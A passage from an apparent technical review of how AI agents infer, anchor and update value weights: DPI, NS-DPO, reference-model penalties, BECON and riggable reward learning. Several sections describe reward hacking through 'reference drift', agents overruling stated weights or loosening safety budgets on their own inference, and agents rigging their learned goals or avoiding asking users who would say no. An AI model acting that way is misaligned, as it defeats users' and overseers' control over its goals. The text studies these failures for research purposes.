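DPI's prior, N(0, I), always pulls towards equal weights, even if an agent with two objectives has had a weight of 0.9 on safety for the last thousand steps. Cao and colleagues' description of the prior as "anchoring values unless evidence strongly suggests change" could therefore mislead, because it sounds as if the agent holds on to its current values.

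The prior doesn't contain the designer's values either. A designer might want hazards to have a weight of 0.7, but N(0, I) doesn't encode that preference.

To see how hard the prior pulls, take the hazard example again, where the returns of 3 and −4 differ by 7. If w is the weight on progress and d is the gap between the two hidden scores, the posterior peaks where

d = 14β w(1 − w)

| β | Weight on progress | Weight on hazards |
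|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Cao and colleagues set β to 1, which suggests that the middle row applies. But their list of settings also includes a 0.1 multiplier on the prior term. Only the ratio between evidence and prior affects the peak, so this multiplier is equivalent to raising β to 10. If their code uses it, the last row applies and the anchor is weak.

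The anchor's strength also depends on the units of the rewards. A gap of 70 between the returns with β = 1 has the same effect as a gap of 7 with β = 10. Gaps of that size are possible in the maze, where the agent loses a point at every step and its discounted return for time alone can fall to −87. Standardising each group of rewards in DPI, as Namura and colleagues did while training their robot's policy, would make the anchor's strength more predictable.

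A designer could instead centre the prior on the intended values. With β = 1 and a prior centred on a hazard weight of 0.7, the hazard weight at the peak is 0.20, barely higher than the 0.15 for a prior centred on equal weights. Narrowing the prior by reducing the standard deviation of each score from 1 to 0.3 raises the hazard weight at the peak to 0.64. So a prior centred on the intended values gives little protection unless it is also narrow.

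### Letting the anchor move

A moving anchor uses today's belief as the starting point for tomorrow's.

The simplest model follows a single number, x, which could be the gap between two scores. A gap of 0 means equal weights, and a gap of 3 means weights of 0.95 and 0.05. The model assumes that the true gap takes a small random step each time, and that the agent sees it only through noisy evidence:

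x_t = x_{t−1} + drift, with variance q

evidence_t = x_t + noise, with variance r

The standard way to estimate x is the Kalman filter. Let P be the variance of the agent's belief after the previous piece of evidence.

1. The true gap may have moved since then, so the variance grows to P + q.
2. The agent moves its estimate part of the way towards the new evidence. The fraction it moves is the gain, K = (P + q)/(P + q + r).
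3. The evidence reduces the variance to (1 − K)(P + q), which equals Kr.

After many steps the variance settles, so P = Kr. Substituting this into the formula for the gain gives

K² + ρK − ρ = 0, so K = (√(ρ² + 4ρ) − ρ)/2

where ρ = q/r. If the drift variance is 1% of the noise variance, the gain is 0.095. If the two are equal, it is 0.62.

| Gain | Steps to cover 90% of a sudden change | Lag if the true gap rises by 0.1 per step | Error from noise if the true gap is constant |
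|---|---|---|---|
| 0.095 | 23 | 0.95 | 22% of the noise |
| 0.62 | 3 | 0.06 | 67% of the noise |

(The last column compares standard deviations.) A higher gain makes the estimate follow real changes faster but also lets in more noise. The Kalman filter gives the best compromise only if the designer knows how fast the true weights drift and how noisy the evidence is, and both are hard to measure when the weights are hidden.

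### A small bias, repeated a thousand times

Now suppose the evidence always points 0.1 above the agent's current estimate. Circular evidence like DPI's can behave this way.

With a gain of 0.095, the estimate rises by 0.0095 per step. After 1,000 steps it has risen by 9.5 units, and the weights, which started equal, are 0.9999 and 0.0001. Nothing stops it from rising further, because each new belief becomes the next anchor.

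This happens only if the bias follows the estimate. If the evidence were always 0.1 above the *true* gap, the estimate would settle 0.1 too high.

A fixed anchor stops the drift. Suppose another agent moves by the full 0.1 at each step, but the anchor then lets it keep only 90% of its distance from zero:

x ← 0.9 × (x + 0.1)

This agent settles at 0.9, where the pull back exactly cancels the next push. Its larger weight is 0.71.

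A short test could easily miss the difference. After 100 steps, the agent with the moving anchor has reached 0.95, which gives it a weight of 0.72.

But a fixed anchor also limits justified changes. Suppose the true gap moves from 0 to 3 and the evidence is accurate. The table compares agents that all have a gain of 0.095 but move different fractions of the way back to a fixed anchor after each update.

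| Pull per step | Position after 1,000 steps of the 0.1 bias | Final estimate when the true gap is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5, still rising | 3.00 (weight 0.95) |
| 1% | 0.94 | 2.71 (weight 0.94) |
| 10% | 0.09 | 1.38 (weight 0.80) |

With a 10% pull, the agent never reaches the right weights, no matter how much accurate evidence it gets. A 1% pull looks like a good compromise here only because the bias is small. If the bias were 1 instead of 0.1, the agent with the 1% pull would end up at 9.4.

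The pull toward the anchor depends only on how far the agent is from it, not on why the agent moved. To choose the strength of the pull, a designer needs some idea of how large a justified change could be and how biased the evidence is.

### Discounting old comparisons

A moving anchor gradually discounts older evidence. With a gain of 0.095, each piece of evidence loses 9.5% of its remaining influence at every step. *Right Now, Wrong Then* applies the same idea in non-stationary direct preference optimisation (NS-DPO), a method for training language models on people's choices between pairs of answers.

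NS-DPO starts from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that someone prefers answer a to answer b depends on the difference between their rewards:

p(a preferred to b at time t) = σ(r(a, t) − r(b, t))

Here σ is the logistic function, so a difference of 0 gives a 50% chance and a difference of 1 gives 73%. The usual model has no t, and including it makes the model "dynamic" because the rewards for the same two answers can change from month to month.

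Ordinary direct preference optimisation (DPO) doesn't train a separate model of the reward. It treats an answer's reward as a measure of how much more probable the trained model makes that answer than a fixed reference model does:

r(a) = τ log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) + constant

The constant is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. Training then makes the preferred answers score higher than the rejected ones. NS-DPO multiplies each comparison's contribution to the loss by a discount that depends on its age:

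loss = sum of γ^(T − t − 1) × [−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))]

T is the present and t is when the person made the choice. With γ = 0.95, a comparison loses half its influence about every 14 steps. With γ = 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

NS-DPO discounts old data but keeps the same reference model throughout. People's past preferences can therefore lose their influence while the trained model stays anchored to the original model's behaviour.

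*Right Now, Wrong Then* also proves a limit on how much reward the trained model loses compared with the best model for current preferences. Up to logarithmic factors, the loss is at most proportional to

d × √B / n^(1/4)

where d is the number of parameters, n is the number of comparisons, and B is the most that the true parameters can have moved in total. The movement can be one jump or many small steps. Halving the limit takes sixteen times as much data, compared with four times in standard results for fixed preferences.

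The proof assumes a simplified model, enough data from every period, and a known value of B. B also determines the discount, γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)). The result is most useful when preferences eventually settle down. If they keep changing at a constant rate, B grows in proportion to the amount of data and the limit gets worse over time.

The first experiment was a simulation with 20 comparisons at each of 100 time steps. The true preferences stayed constant for the first third, rotated gradually during the second, and stayed constant in the last. The best discount γ is about 0.94 according to the formula. In practice the value of γ mattered little, since NS-DPO predicted more than 80% of new choices correctly with any γ from 0.5 to 0.97.

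The simulation also tested a sliding window, which gives full weight to recent comparisons and ignores older ones. A 33-step window worked best, covering almost exactly the final stretch of constant preferences. A 10-step window reached similar accuracy but trained more slowly, and windows longer than 33 steps did worse because they included outdated choices. NS-DPO was less sensitive to its discount setting and needed fewer training steps. A designer who doesn't know when preferences last changed would probably find a discount easier to choose than a window.

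The other experiments fine-tuned a language model, Llama 2, on three datasets with simulated drift.

- In one, survey answers shifted from American opinions to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO predicted over 60% of the final preferences correctly, compared with about 55% for methods that ignore time. Writing the date into the prompt didn't help much.
- In another, the preferences came from one automated scorer until step 51, 66 or 81 and from a different scorer afterwards.
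- The third switched from a scorer for helpfulness to a scorer for safety. When the change was gradual, NS-DPO led ordinary DPO by more than 10 percentage points.

When most preferences had flipped suddenly, shortly before the present, NS-DPO led by up to 20 points. When preferences hadn't changed, it did as well as DPO, even though a discount of 0.95 reduces the total influence of the data to about a fifth.

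For sudden changes in the helpfulness and safety data, however, the experimenters calculated γ from the step at which the change happened, which a developer with real data wouldn't know. The calculation gives about 0.91 for a change at step 51 and 0.76 for one at step 81. The scorer-switching experiment is better evidence on this point because it used γ = 0.95 throughout.

Discounting older comparisons also gives recent ones more influence, including any that are biased. A designer could discount some kinds of preference more slowly than others, as some assistants' memory systems do, but would then have to decide which preferences ought to last.

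### Charging for abrupt changes

Another way to limit change is to penalise differences between consecutive weights, as Namura and colleagues did for their robot. Their penalty is

λ_t |ω_t − ω_{t−1}|²

The multiplier λ_t falls from 0.5 when the robot is stable to 0.02 when conditions change quickly. The network that sets the weights also updates them only once every four control steps (0.08 seconds).

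In one recorded run, the weight on keeping the boxes in place was about 0.95 while the robot stood still. It fell to between 0.5 and 0.7 when the robot began to walk, then rose to about 0.8 going up a slope and 0.9 coming down. So the penalty left room for large changes. Namura and colleagues didn't test the robot without the penalty, so its contribution to the robot's success is unknown.

Because the penalty squares each change, spreading a change over several steps reduces the total penalty. If the weights go from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.2) at once, the squared distance is 0.72. If they get there in ten equal steps, the squared distances add up to only 0.072. The penalty helps against sudden swings but offers almost no protection against a slow drift like the one in the bias example, so penalizing changes in the weights can't replace a fixed anchor.

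*Time-Consistent Robust Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning via a Bellman–Isaacs Weight-Adversary Recursion* (2026) uses a switching cost for a different purpose, to restrain an adversary that changes the weights step by step during training to make the agent do badly. The switching cost penalizes changes that are too abrupt. Without it, the adversary could shift the weight at every step to whichever objective the agent was neglecting, and the agent would prepare for shifts that are unlikely in practice.

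The resulting policies handled changing weights better than standard weight-conditioned policies, including in tests against separately trained adversaries. The method makes an agent more robust to changes in its weights, but doesn't limit how far those weights can move.

### Fixed and moving reference models

Companies and researchers who fine-tune language models face a similar choice between fixed and moving anchors. In reinforcement learning, they often reward a model for good answers but subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model:

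reward − c × KL(current model ‖ reference model)

Here c is the strength of the anchor, and the reference is usually the model at the start of training. It anchors the model's behaviour, not a set of value weights, so the evidence applies to agents like DPI only by analogy.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that in long training runs, the penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model can come to dominate the loss, so the model learns less and less from each update. The solution was to periodically replace the reference with a recent copy of the model.

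Simply weakening the penalty may not work. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, with a constructed example. The original model gives the best answer at least one time in six. During training, the average reward keeps rising, but the best answer becomes exponentially rare, and the model then needs an exponentially long time to recover it.

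To see how this can begin, suppose a model gives the best answer (worth 1 point) a sixth of the time and a decent answer (worth 0.9) half the time. Its other answers are all different and worth 0. The decent answer comes up three times as often as the best one, so training reinforces it more. A small update raises the average reward but makes the best answer slightly less likely.

A penalty with a fixed reference doesn't prevent this. It has to be weak enough to let the model improve a lot, and in the constructed case a penalty that weak has no significant effect until the best answer has almost disappeared. If developers keep resetting the reference, the model can move far from the original over many stages, even with a strong penalty at each stage. Huang and colleagues proved that several algorithms of this kind avoid the problem in a simplified setting. They measure success by the reward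 used in training, so their proof doesn't cover the case where that reward is wrong.

Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, moved the reference gradually by making it a running average of the model's own parameters:

reference ← η × reference + (1 − η) × current model

In the experiments, η = 0.99 with an update every ten steps worked best. When a model answered questions using a search engine, the moving anchor raised average accuracy from 31.2% to 34.8%. A further change to the penalty calculation raised it to 42.5%, so most of the total gain came from that change.

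Their equations also show what a moving average does under a constant push. Let k be the fraction of the model's distance from the reference that the penalty removes at each step. Once the distance between the model and its reference has settled, the model moves at this fraction of its unrestrained speed:

(1 − η)/(1 − η + k)

With η = 0.99 and k = 0.09, this is a tenth. A push of 0.1 per step would move the model about 11 units in 1,000 steps, whereas with a fixed anchor (η = 1) the model would stop after 1.1 units. The calculation assumes that the push and the pull stay constant, but it matches the bias example, in which a moving anchor slows the drift without stopping it as a fixed anchor does.

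Some developers use no anchor. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) lists several projects that improved performance without a penalty, but Zhang and Ba needed a small one to keep training from collapsing when they updated all of a model's parameters.

*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) proposes a penalty that gets stronger when the model's answers get worse and weaker when they improve. The reference model makes minimal corrections to each answer, and the penalty is based on those corrections. Models trained this way earned much higher rewards on dialogue and coding tasks while remaining stable, even when they ended up far from the reference.

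Much of this evidence comes from tasks where a program can check the answer, and a model that moves a long way to get more maths problems right has probably improved. But rewards can be wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a failure called "reference drift", in which a model's reward rises steadily while its performance on a separate test falls, typically between steps 100 and 300. The model is exploiting flaws in the reward, and the penalty is too weak to stop it. The usual recommendation is to keep the original reference and either strengthen the penalty or stop training earlier, because refreshing the reference weakens the anchor to the original model.

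Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, offer some contrary evidence. They used a learned, and therefore imperfect, reward to train models to summarise text. Resetting the reference improved the results and led the models to regions where the learned reward was more accurate. Their explanation is that flaws in a reward often form sharp peaks, where a small change in the model makes a large difference to its score, and that resets steer training towards flatter regions.

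They got even better results by penalising steepness directly, without a reference model. However, their theory doesn't rule out a flat region where the reward is wrong everywhere. An agent whose returns confirm whatever weights it already has could be in such a region.

Value weights usually can't be checked against a known correct answer, so they are closer to the cases with imperfect rewards than to maths problems. This favours keeping a fixed reference, even if the anchor itself moves. *What Broke & Why* detects reference drift by tracking the model's distance from a frozen copy of the original. A designer could do the same with value weights by letting the agent update from its latest belief while recording how far the weights have moved from those someone originally approved. A large distance would be a reason for a person to check the new weights, though not proof that they are wrong.

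## When should an agent trust its inferred weights over the ones it was given?

People can restate their priorities while an agent is working. The agent then has both the weights someone gave it and the weights it infers from its history, and the two may disagree. BECON, the method that Bui and Huynh tested on drifting weights, blends the two sets. It also blends the given and inferred values of a safety budget, which limits how much cost the agent may incur at each step.

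### How BECON blends the two

In BECON's model, the true weights move part of the way towards a random target:

ω_{t+1} = (1 − ρ)ω_t + ρ × target

The budget moves in the same way as the weights, but at its own rate. In the simulations, both change every 50 steps, when the weights move 25% of the way to their new target and the budget moves 30% of the way to its own. The agent receives only the stated weights, with random noise added, and the stated budget, which arrives 20 steps late.

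A recurrent network reads the recent history, which includes states, actions, costs, the reward on each objective, and past stated weights and budgets. It outputs a normal distribution over 64 numbers, which Bui and Huynh call the belief. Other networks turn this belief into inferred weights, an inferred budget, and an uncertainty u for each objective. The uncertainty sets a gate, α:

α = α_max × exp(−u)

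blended weight = (1 − α) × stated weight + α × inferred weight

The constant α_max caps the influence of the inferred weights, however confident the agent is. Suppose α_max is 0.8, the stated weight on speed is 0.5 and the inferred weight is 0.9.

| Uncertainty u | Gate α | Blended weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.54 |

Each objective has its own gate, so the blended weights may not sum to one. If u is 0.1 for speed and 2 for a second objective, the blended weights are (0.79, 0.46). BECON then replaces them with the nearest valid weights, (0.67, 0.33).

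### What can the history reveal?

Bui and Huynh write that recent rewards and costs provide "indirect evidence" about the true weights. In their own model, they don't. As in Cao and colleagues' environments, an action has the same effects whatever the true weights are, and the agent chooses its actions from what it has already seen. The observed states and rewards therefore cancel out of Bayes' rule:

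p(ω | history) ∝ p(stated weights | ω) × p(ω)

The same is true of the budget, because an action costs the same whatever the limit is. The agent can learn about either one only from past statements.

Rewards would be informative if the agent saw only the weighted total, ω·r, as in Yang and colleagues' tasks with hidden weights. The history would also help if priorities depended on circumstances, such as when people care more about speed near a deadline. But the targets in BECON's simulations are random.

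Averaging old statements can still reduce noise. Bui and Huynh give the noise level as 0.15. If this is a standard deviation and the errors are independent, the average of eight statements has an error of about 0.05, as long as the weights didn't change over that period. But old statements can't make up for the delay in the budget. After each change, the stated budget is wrong for 20 of the next 50 steps, and nothing in the history indicates the new budget.

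They also can't correct a lasting mistake. If a user keeps stating a weight of 0.5 but really wants 0.9, more history of this kind won't reveal it. Bui and Huynh's theory rules this case out by assuming that a longer history would identify fixed weights ever more accurately.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that combining two sources of evidence reduces ambiguity when each resolves something the other does not. More statements from the same user are unlikely to resolve what the earlier ones left unclear, but a record of the user's choices might.

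### How well does blending work?

BECON outscored COLA, Q-Pensieve and GPI-LS on all eight drifting tasks. The table gives the average reward per step under the true weights, first over whole episodes and then just after a change in the weights or budget.

| Task (number of objectives) | BECON | Best other method | BECON after a change | Best other method after a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (2) | 4.68 | 4.32 | 4.76 | 4.38 |
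| Ant (3) | 3.64 | 3.17 | 3.71 | 3.25 |
| Ant (4) | 9.33 | 8.57 | 9.44 | 8.76 |
| Ant (5) | 3.75 | 3.20 | 3.73 | 3.16 |
| Humanoid (2) | 4.45 | 3.37 | 4.49 | 3.33 |
| HalfCheetah (2) | 4.58 | 4.41 | 4.58 | 4.40 |
| HalfCheetah (5) | 5.63 | 5.03 | 5.81 | 4.11 |
| Building (9) | 7.08 | 7.03 | 7.09 | 7.05 |

(Ant is a four-legged robot, and Building is the heating and cooling of a large office.) In most tasks, the best scores barely differ between the two periods, so there is little sign that a change sets agents back and that BECON helps them recover faster. The exception, and the best evidence that BECON helps an agent adapt, is HalfCheetah with five objectives, where COLA's score falls from 5.03 overall to 3.51 after a change, while BECON's rises slightly.

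The comparison doesn't include an agent that acts on the average of the last few stated weights. Such an agent might do nearly as well, because the past statements contain all the information about the weights that is in the history.

Bui and Huynh also varied α_max. When it is 0, the agent acts on the stated weights, although its policy still receives the belief as an input.

| α_max | HalfCheetah (2) | Ant (4) | HalfCheetah (5) |
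|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.41 | 8.46 | 5.31 |
| 0.25 | 4.49 | 8.47 | 6.94 |
| 0.5 | 4.49 | 8.45 | 5.67 |
| 0.75 | 4.26 | 8.50 | 4.81 |
| 1 | 3.84 | 8.42 | 1.66 |

A little blending helps a lot in the last task but hardly at all in the other two. Removing the cap makes the agent do much worse in the last task than if it had never corrected the stated weights.

In Ant, the history seems to help in some other way. Removing it lowers the score from 8.60 (with a four-step window) to 7.33, yet α_max makes almost no difference. The policy may be using the belief as a general memory. These tests have no error bars, and the five-objective HalfCheetah scores vary erratically with window length (6.98 at four steps, 4.16 at eight and 5.92 at sixteen), so small differences are weak evidence.

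### Is the agent's uncertainty accurate?

Blending works only if u is high when the inferred weights are wrong. Bui and Huynh derive the best possible gate for the case where both sets of weights have independent errors that average zero:

best α = (stated error)² / ((stated error)² + (inferred error)²)

Suppose the error in the inferred weights has a standard deviation of 0.1. The best gate is 0.94 if the error in the stated weights has a standard deviation of 0.4, but only 0.04 if it is 0.02. BECON's gate has no separate term for the error in the stated weights. Training may adjust u to the usual size of that error, but an agent that moved to a user whose stated weights were more reliable could keep overruling them.

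The errors in the given and inferred weights are also unlikely to be independent, because the inferred weights come from earlier statements and can repeat their mistakes. If both errors are the same size and have a correlation of 0.9, the best blend has a mean squared error 5% lower than either set of weights alone. If the errors were independent, it would be 50% lower.

BECON's listed training losses train the belief to predict rewards and costs and to reproduce the stated weights, but none makes u accurate by comparing it with the actual error in the inferred weights. Bui and Huynh prove that when the belief is narrow, the inferred weights vary little from one draw to the next. The belief's width, like that of DPI's posterior, therefore measures consistency. A network that always inferred a weight of 0.9 would be perfectly consistent but wrong for a user who wanted 0.2. Bui and Huynh don't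 report how close the inferred weights came to the true ones, though their simulations contain both.

Research on language models has tested such beliefs more directly. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu (2025) trained models to infer a user's preferences from repeated choices. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that models without this training often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

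*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis et al., 2026) examined what these models had learned. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user prefers. The user's weights on price, duration, stops and departure time stay fixed, so an ideal observer's belief about them can be calculated exactly. One model was trained on the user's true choices and another on the ideal observer's recommendations, including its mistakes.

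The second model agreed with the ideal observer 84% of the time, against 69% for the first. Its uncertainty also correlated more strongly with the ideal observer's, at 0.61 against 0.30. But both models were more decisive than the evidence justified. A designer could train BECON's gate in a similar way, since they can compute or closely approximate the ideal belief in a simulation with known noise and drift.

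### When statements and choices disagree

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared how well an AI agent could predict people's choices from their instructions and from their past choices. In the experiment, 267 people each chose between two lotteries 13 times, then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose for them. The agent, Claude Opus 4.5, predicted 74% of their later choices from the earlier ones, 71% from the instructions, and 65% with no information about the person. Two well-chosen past choices were as useful as the instructions.

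Past choices and instructions led to different predictions in 25% of cases. Together, these figures imply that the choices were right in about 56% of the disagreements, and that predictions were right about 80% of the time when the two agreed. An agent should therefore be less confident when they disagree, but it has only a weak reason to side with the choices. When Claude had both and they conflicted, it followed the instructions 67% of the time, compared with 49% for GPT-5.4. Users can't easily settle the disagreement either. Among those for whom one source worked better, only 56% picked that source, which is not reliably better than guessing.

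BECON's gate doesn't account for disagreement. In *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) argue that when two confident sources conflict, at least one must be wrong, so the agent should become less certain. In their example, Alice says she wants the shortest flight but has usually chosen cheap ones. The table scores four flights by cost and hours, and lower scores are better.

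| Flight | Stated: 0.1 cost, 0.9 time | Inferred: 0.9 cost, 0.1 time | Equal blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | 8.2 | **1.8** | 5.0 |
| $2, 5 hours | 4.7 | 2.3 | **3.5** |
| $6, 2 hours | 2.4 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| $9, 1 hour | **1.8** | 8.2 | 5.0 |

The blend picks a flight that neither source recommends. This is reasonable if the agent must book immediately and trusts both sources equally. But the blended weights are the same as those of someone who definitely wants a compromise, so an agent that keeps only the blend has no reason to check with Alice first. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) describes a simpler blend that adds the two rewards using a fixed multiplier, and notes that the conflict between them remains.

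Krasheninnikov and colleagues would keep a range of plausible weights and penalise actions that make any of them harder to satisfy later. The penalty applies to single actions, not whole plans. An agent could therefore search for and compare flights, but pause before buying a non-refundable ticket.

Even a recent statement can also be a poor guide to a situation its author never considered. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats a stated reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind, and has the agent avoid states where the true reward is very uncertain.

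### Confident but wrong

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers a person's preferences from their orders. It proves that if the person sometimes makes mistakes, an ideal robot of this kind does better than one that follows every order, provided it has the right model of the person. In simulations, robots whose models left out features that the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Including irrelevant features was much safer, because it made the robots more obedient.

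Milli and colleagues also found a way to detect a bad model. The robot obeys the first ten orders whatever it infers. For each order, it finds the preferences that best explain that order alone and checks whether they would lead to the same action. A good model should almost always pass this test, because a single order is easy to explain. If the model often fails, it is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying.

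An agent like BECON could take a similar test by predicting the next stated weights. It would act on the stated weights until its predictions were accurate. The test would detect a badly trained belief, but not a user whose statements are consistently wrong.

### Unsure now, or expecting a change?

An agent can be certain of the current weights and still expect them to change. If the weight on speed is 0.8 and BECON's random targets average 0.5, the expected weight is 0.725 after one change and about 0.6 after four changes, which take 200 steps. The agent should use 0.8 for an action with an immediate benefit, but about 0.6 for one whose benefit comes 200 steps later.

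Now suppose the weight will never change, but the agent can't tell whether it is 0.6 or 1. The average is again 0.8. This agent can use 0.8 for both near and distant rewards, and it gains from learning more before it commits.

BECON's gate handles only uncertainty about the present. Its critic weights all estimated future returns by the current blend, as if the weights would stay the same.

### Should a safety limit be allowed to drift?

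BECON's estimate of the safety budget can rise or fall. Suppose the stated budget is 0.010 and the agent infers 0.018. With a gate of 0.72, it acts on a budget of 0.0158, well over the stated limit.

There are good reasons to let limits change. A robot should use less force when a child enters the room, because a limit set for an empty room may be dangerously loose. During an emergency, an operator may accept more wear on the machine. A fixed limit has to be strict enough for the worst case, which may make the agent much less useful the rest of the time. Bui and Huynh argue that the agent should adapt to its context because acceptable energy use and risk depend on it.

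However, a safety limit is most valuable when the agent's judgement is wrong, and BECON bases the limit on the same belief as the weights. A single mistake can make the agent both overvalue speed and accept more risk to achieve it. BECON also sets the budget's gate to the average of the objectives' gates, so an agent that is sure how much its user values speed will rely more on its own guess about the safety limit. The budget applies to each step separately, so an agent can stay within it while the total cost keeps growing, as Bui and Huynh acknowledge.

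*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes a stricter separation for shutdown instructions, in which an agent's preferences about being shut down and its preferences about task outcomes do not depend on each other. Extending this to other safety limits would rule out BECON's shared gate.

The experiments do little to settle the question, because the limits were easy to meet. The cost is 0.01 times the average squared action. In most tasks, actions lie between −1 and 1, so the cost can never exceed 0.01, the limit in the main fixed-budget tests. With drifting budgets of 0.005 to 0.020, BECON never exceeded the limit, but each of the other three methods exceeded it in only one task out of eight, and in less than 0.3% of cases. When Bui and Huynh removed BECON's safety penalty in five fixed-budget tasks, its average cost stayed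 below 0.002.

Under a tighter fixed limit of 0.005, BECON had no violations in Building or the five-objective HalfCheetah task, while COLA's violation rates were 100% and 55%. This shows that BECON's policies use little effort, but because the limit was fixed, it doesn't show that they can infer a changing one. Letting the safety penalty vary with context barely raised the average reward under drift in the two tasks where Bui and Huynh tested it, from 4.06 to 4.08 and from 4.50 to 4.53.

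A safer rule would be to act on the lower of the stated and inferred budgets. The agent could then become more careful on its own but would need someone's permission to take more risk. Some designs for personal assistants are stricter still and keep their safety thresholds fixed. Under the one-way rule, however, an agent with an outdated, overly strict limit would have to wait for a person to relax it, even in an emergency. The rule also wouldn't help when the stated limit is too loose and the agent fails to notice.

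## What if the agent can influence the preferences it infers?

BECON's agent can misjudge its user's priorities, but nothing it does can change them. Real people are different. An agent that chooses its own questions can affect the answers it gets, and an assistant that talks to someone every day can affect what that person wants. Either way, the agent may end up with preferences that are easy to satisfy instead of the right ones. (Outsiders can also plant false preferences in an assistant, but here the influence comes from the agent itself.)

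### Choosing which parent to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their goal while already pursuing it. In its main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, then adopts the goal that parent names. Banking is easier to succeed at, so the child earns 10 points with the banker goal but 1 with the doctor goal.

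How much the child can influence its own goal depends on what the parents would say.

| What the child knows | What choosing a parent does | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but it doesn't know on which career | Nothing | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other | May change the answer, but not its probability | Unriggable but influenceable |
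| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Decides the answer | Riggable |

When the child knows what each parent will say, it can get the easier goal by asking its mother, but it learns nothing from her answer.

Learning is riggable if its expected outcome depends on what the learner does. Formally, it is unriggable if

Σ_h P(h | π) × E[R | h] is the same for every policy π

Here h is a complete history of actions and observations, and E[R | h] is the average reward function the agent would hold after that history. The condition must hold from every point in an episode, not just the start. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, the average is half banker and half doctor whichever parent the child asks, so the learning is unriggable.

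To be uninfluenceable, learning has to meet a stricter condition. Facts about the world must determine how probable each reward function is, so that the agent's actions can only help it discover those facts:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

where μ stands for a possible world. The child with independent parents fails this test. Take the world in which the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor. Asking her makes the banker goal certain and asking him makes the doctor goal certain, so no single value of P(R | μ) fits both.

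Armstrong and colleagues proved that all uninfluenceable learning is unriggable. They also proved a partial converse: for any unriggable process, one can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history, though this may require allowing more possible worlds. An agent that maximises expected reward would behave the same way under both.

The constructed process can produce strange goals, though. For the independent parents, it assigns 1.5 times the banker reward minus 0.5 times the doctor reward if both parents would say "banker", and an equal mix of the two rewards if they would disagree. Once the child has heard "banker" from either parent, averaging over the other parent's possible answers gives the pure banker reward.

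Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally gets a point for winning. Before the toss, it can switch the reward to losing. The process is unriggable because the chance that the agent will be rewarded for a white win is still one half. But the agent makes the switch because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

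Riggable learning can also make an agent choose an action that gives it less reward whichever goal it has. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 point under either goal. The child still asks her, because it would get 9 points after asking her and only 1 after asking its father. Yet asking the father gives a higher reward both if the goal is to become a banker (10 points instead of 9) and if it is to become a doctor (1 instead of 0). Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent with unriggable learning never makes this mistake, and that any riggable process leads to it under some relabelling of the rewards.

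### Asking what would have happened

Their remedy is to define the goal by what would have happened if the agent had behaved in some fixed way. Suppose someone tells an agent to pursue whatever goal is in a sealed envelope an hour from now. The agent can write its own goal and put it in the envelope. It would gain nothing by tampering if it instead had to pursue the goal that people would have put there had they never switched it on.

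In general, the designer picks a default policy, and the correct goal is whatever the learning process would have produced under that policy:

P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | default policy, μ) × P(R | h)

This makes any learning process uninfluenceable, as long as the agent can work out what would have happened.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the remedy on a 4×3 grid. Money is one square north of the agent's starting square, a stethoscope is one square south, its father is one square west and its mother is two squares east. Each move loses the agent 0.1 points. The default policy is to walk to the mother, so her answer counts as correct. Until it asks a parent, the ordinary agent's goal is an equal mixture of the two careers.

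| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent does | Score by its own goal | True score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother always banker, father always doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both always doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
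| Always the same as each other, but unknown | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother always says banker, the ordinary agent wastes four moves asking a question whose answer it already knows, because its goal changes only after it asks. When both parents always say doctor, it avoids asking for the same reason. Asking would commit it to a goal worth at most 1 point. If it doesn't ask, its goal stays undecided and it counts half of the 10 points for the money. An assistant with this flaw could avoid checking with its user when it expects to hear "no".

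A drawback of the counterfactual remedy is that designers have to settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. With this remedy, if a user changes their mind after watching the agent work, the agent should ignore the change unless it would also have happened under the default policy.

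### Does DPI choose the weights it learns?

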